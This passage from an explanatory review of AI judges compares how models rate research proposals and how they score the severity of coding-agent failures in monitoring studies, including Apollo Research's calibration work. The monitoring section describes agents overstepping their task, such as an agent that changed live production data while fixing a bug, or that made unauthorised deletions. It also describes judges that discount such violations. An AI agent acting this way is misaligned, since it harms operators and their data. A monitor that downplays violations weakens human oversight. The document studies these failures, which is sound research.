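| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, almost every judge was far too lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both excel on JudgeBench, approved more than 70% of the flawed proposals. Filtering with an average judge would only reduce the share of flawed proposals from 42% in the full set to 37% among those approved.

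The strict prompt mostly made the judges less willing to approve anything. Each judge's score is the average of the share of flawed proposals it rejects and the share of sound ones it approves, so guessing scores 50%. The 12 judges average 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%. GPT-5.4 had the best score with the standard prompt, at 70%, but rejected everything with the strict one.

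Newer models are better at judging this kind of work, but the improvement is smaller than on questions with an answer key. On the same measure, OpenAI's flagship model rose from 52% (GPT-4o) to 70% (GPT-5.4), and Google's rose from 56% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 61% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The effect of size is harder to assess. The two Qwen models score 58% and 59%, but the larger one uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, so it isn't larger in every sense. GPT-4o is labeled a reasoning model in the paper, so the paper's labels are little help in assessing the effect of reasoning training.

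Part of the model judges' apparent generosity may come from the labels. The reviewers who supplied them read whole papers, and a plan can look fine until its results reveal a problem. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers rate 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The model judges still approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts called flawed, so missing results don't explain most of the error. After further checks, including comparisons by model scale and instruction tuning, the team concluded that the bias is a real weakness of current models.

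### Rating how serious a failure is

Developers also use judges to rate how badly an AI agent has behaved, which again has no exact answer. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 judges on 2,904 coding sessions. The researchers took real sessions and had a model plant a failure in each, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. The judges knew what type of failure to look for, but not what the model had planted or where. They used a rubric to score the failure's severity from 1 to 10.

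The reference scores came from a longer process in which several models scored and corrected each case after being told what the planted failure was. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own impression in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand.

Larger and newer judges did better on average here, both at ranking the sessions and at getting close to the reference score. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Thinking mode raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.09 for small judges such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 0.69 without it, but hardly changed it for the leading judges. *Multi-Crit* found the same pattern with images. With the sessions, the leading judges may have had little to gain from thinking mode because the prompt required a structured explanation either way, and they usually wrote most of it before giving their score.

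The judges also differed in how severe they were, and these differences persisted. In one of two cases the researchers describe in detail, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved an access token that was public by design.

| Judge | Changed live data | Saved a public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
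| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A developer who reviews every case with a score of 7 or more would review both cases when GPT-5.5 is the judge and neither when Claude Opus 4.8 is. The Claude models often found the violation but discounted it because the work seemed internal or the damage seemed small. The GPT models discounted violations for such reasons less often.

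Asking the same judge again barely reduced its average error. Averaging judges from different companies worked better because their leanings partly cancelled out, but the gain was modest. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, missed the reference score by 0.85 points on average, compared with about 0.9 for the best single judge. Combining judges from the same company was less useful. After subtracting the reference score, Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of different Claude models, and 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

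These results measure agreement with reference scores that models produced. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any judge agreed with the reference. Larger judges from different companies also agreed more with each other. Some of their advantage may therefore come from sharing the tendencies of the models that produced the reference scores. Checking 100 cases by hand reduces this concern but can't rule out a mild bias that the researchers share.

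### Results in place of opinions

Experts can be wrong about which research will turn out well, so some researchers have looked for an alternative to expert agreement that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict how quickly a paper collects citations. The leading models of the time did badly, but the team suspects that citations are a poor measure of good research.

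*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) evaluates models by the results of the experiments they plan. A model plans experiments on one of eight open-ended machine learning tasks, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Sherburn measures how much computation the model needs to match the best human expert's score on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This tests how well a model directs its own research, which may be a different skill from judging somebody else's proposal.

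GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below chance on TASTE, now leads TasteVal, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He adds that the score may involve some leakage and that critics see serious problems with the test. If the result holds up, a model can be better than experts at finding experiments that work while its view of which projects matter is unrelated to theirs. Because nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, it can't show whether the model lacks a kind of judgement that the researchers have or the researchers' preferences are a poor guide to what works.

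The effect of model size on this kind of judging is also unclear. Apollo Research's thinking test and the effort settings in TASTE isolate the effect of reasoning, but most comparisons between larger and smaller judges change more than size.

Outcome tests like TasteVal work only when an experiment produces a score within days. Much safety research concerns how future systems might behave, and its results may not arrive for years. Until they do, expert opinion remains the standard, even though experts make mistakes.
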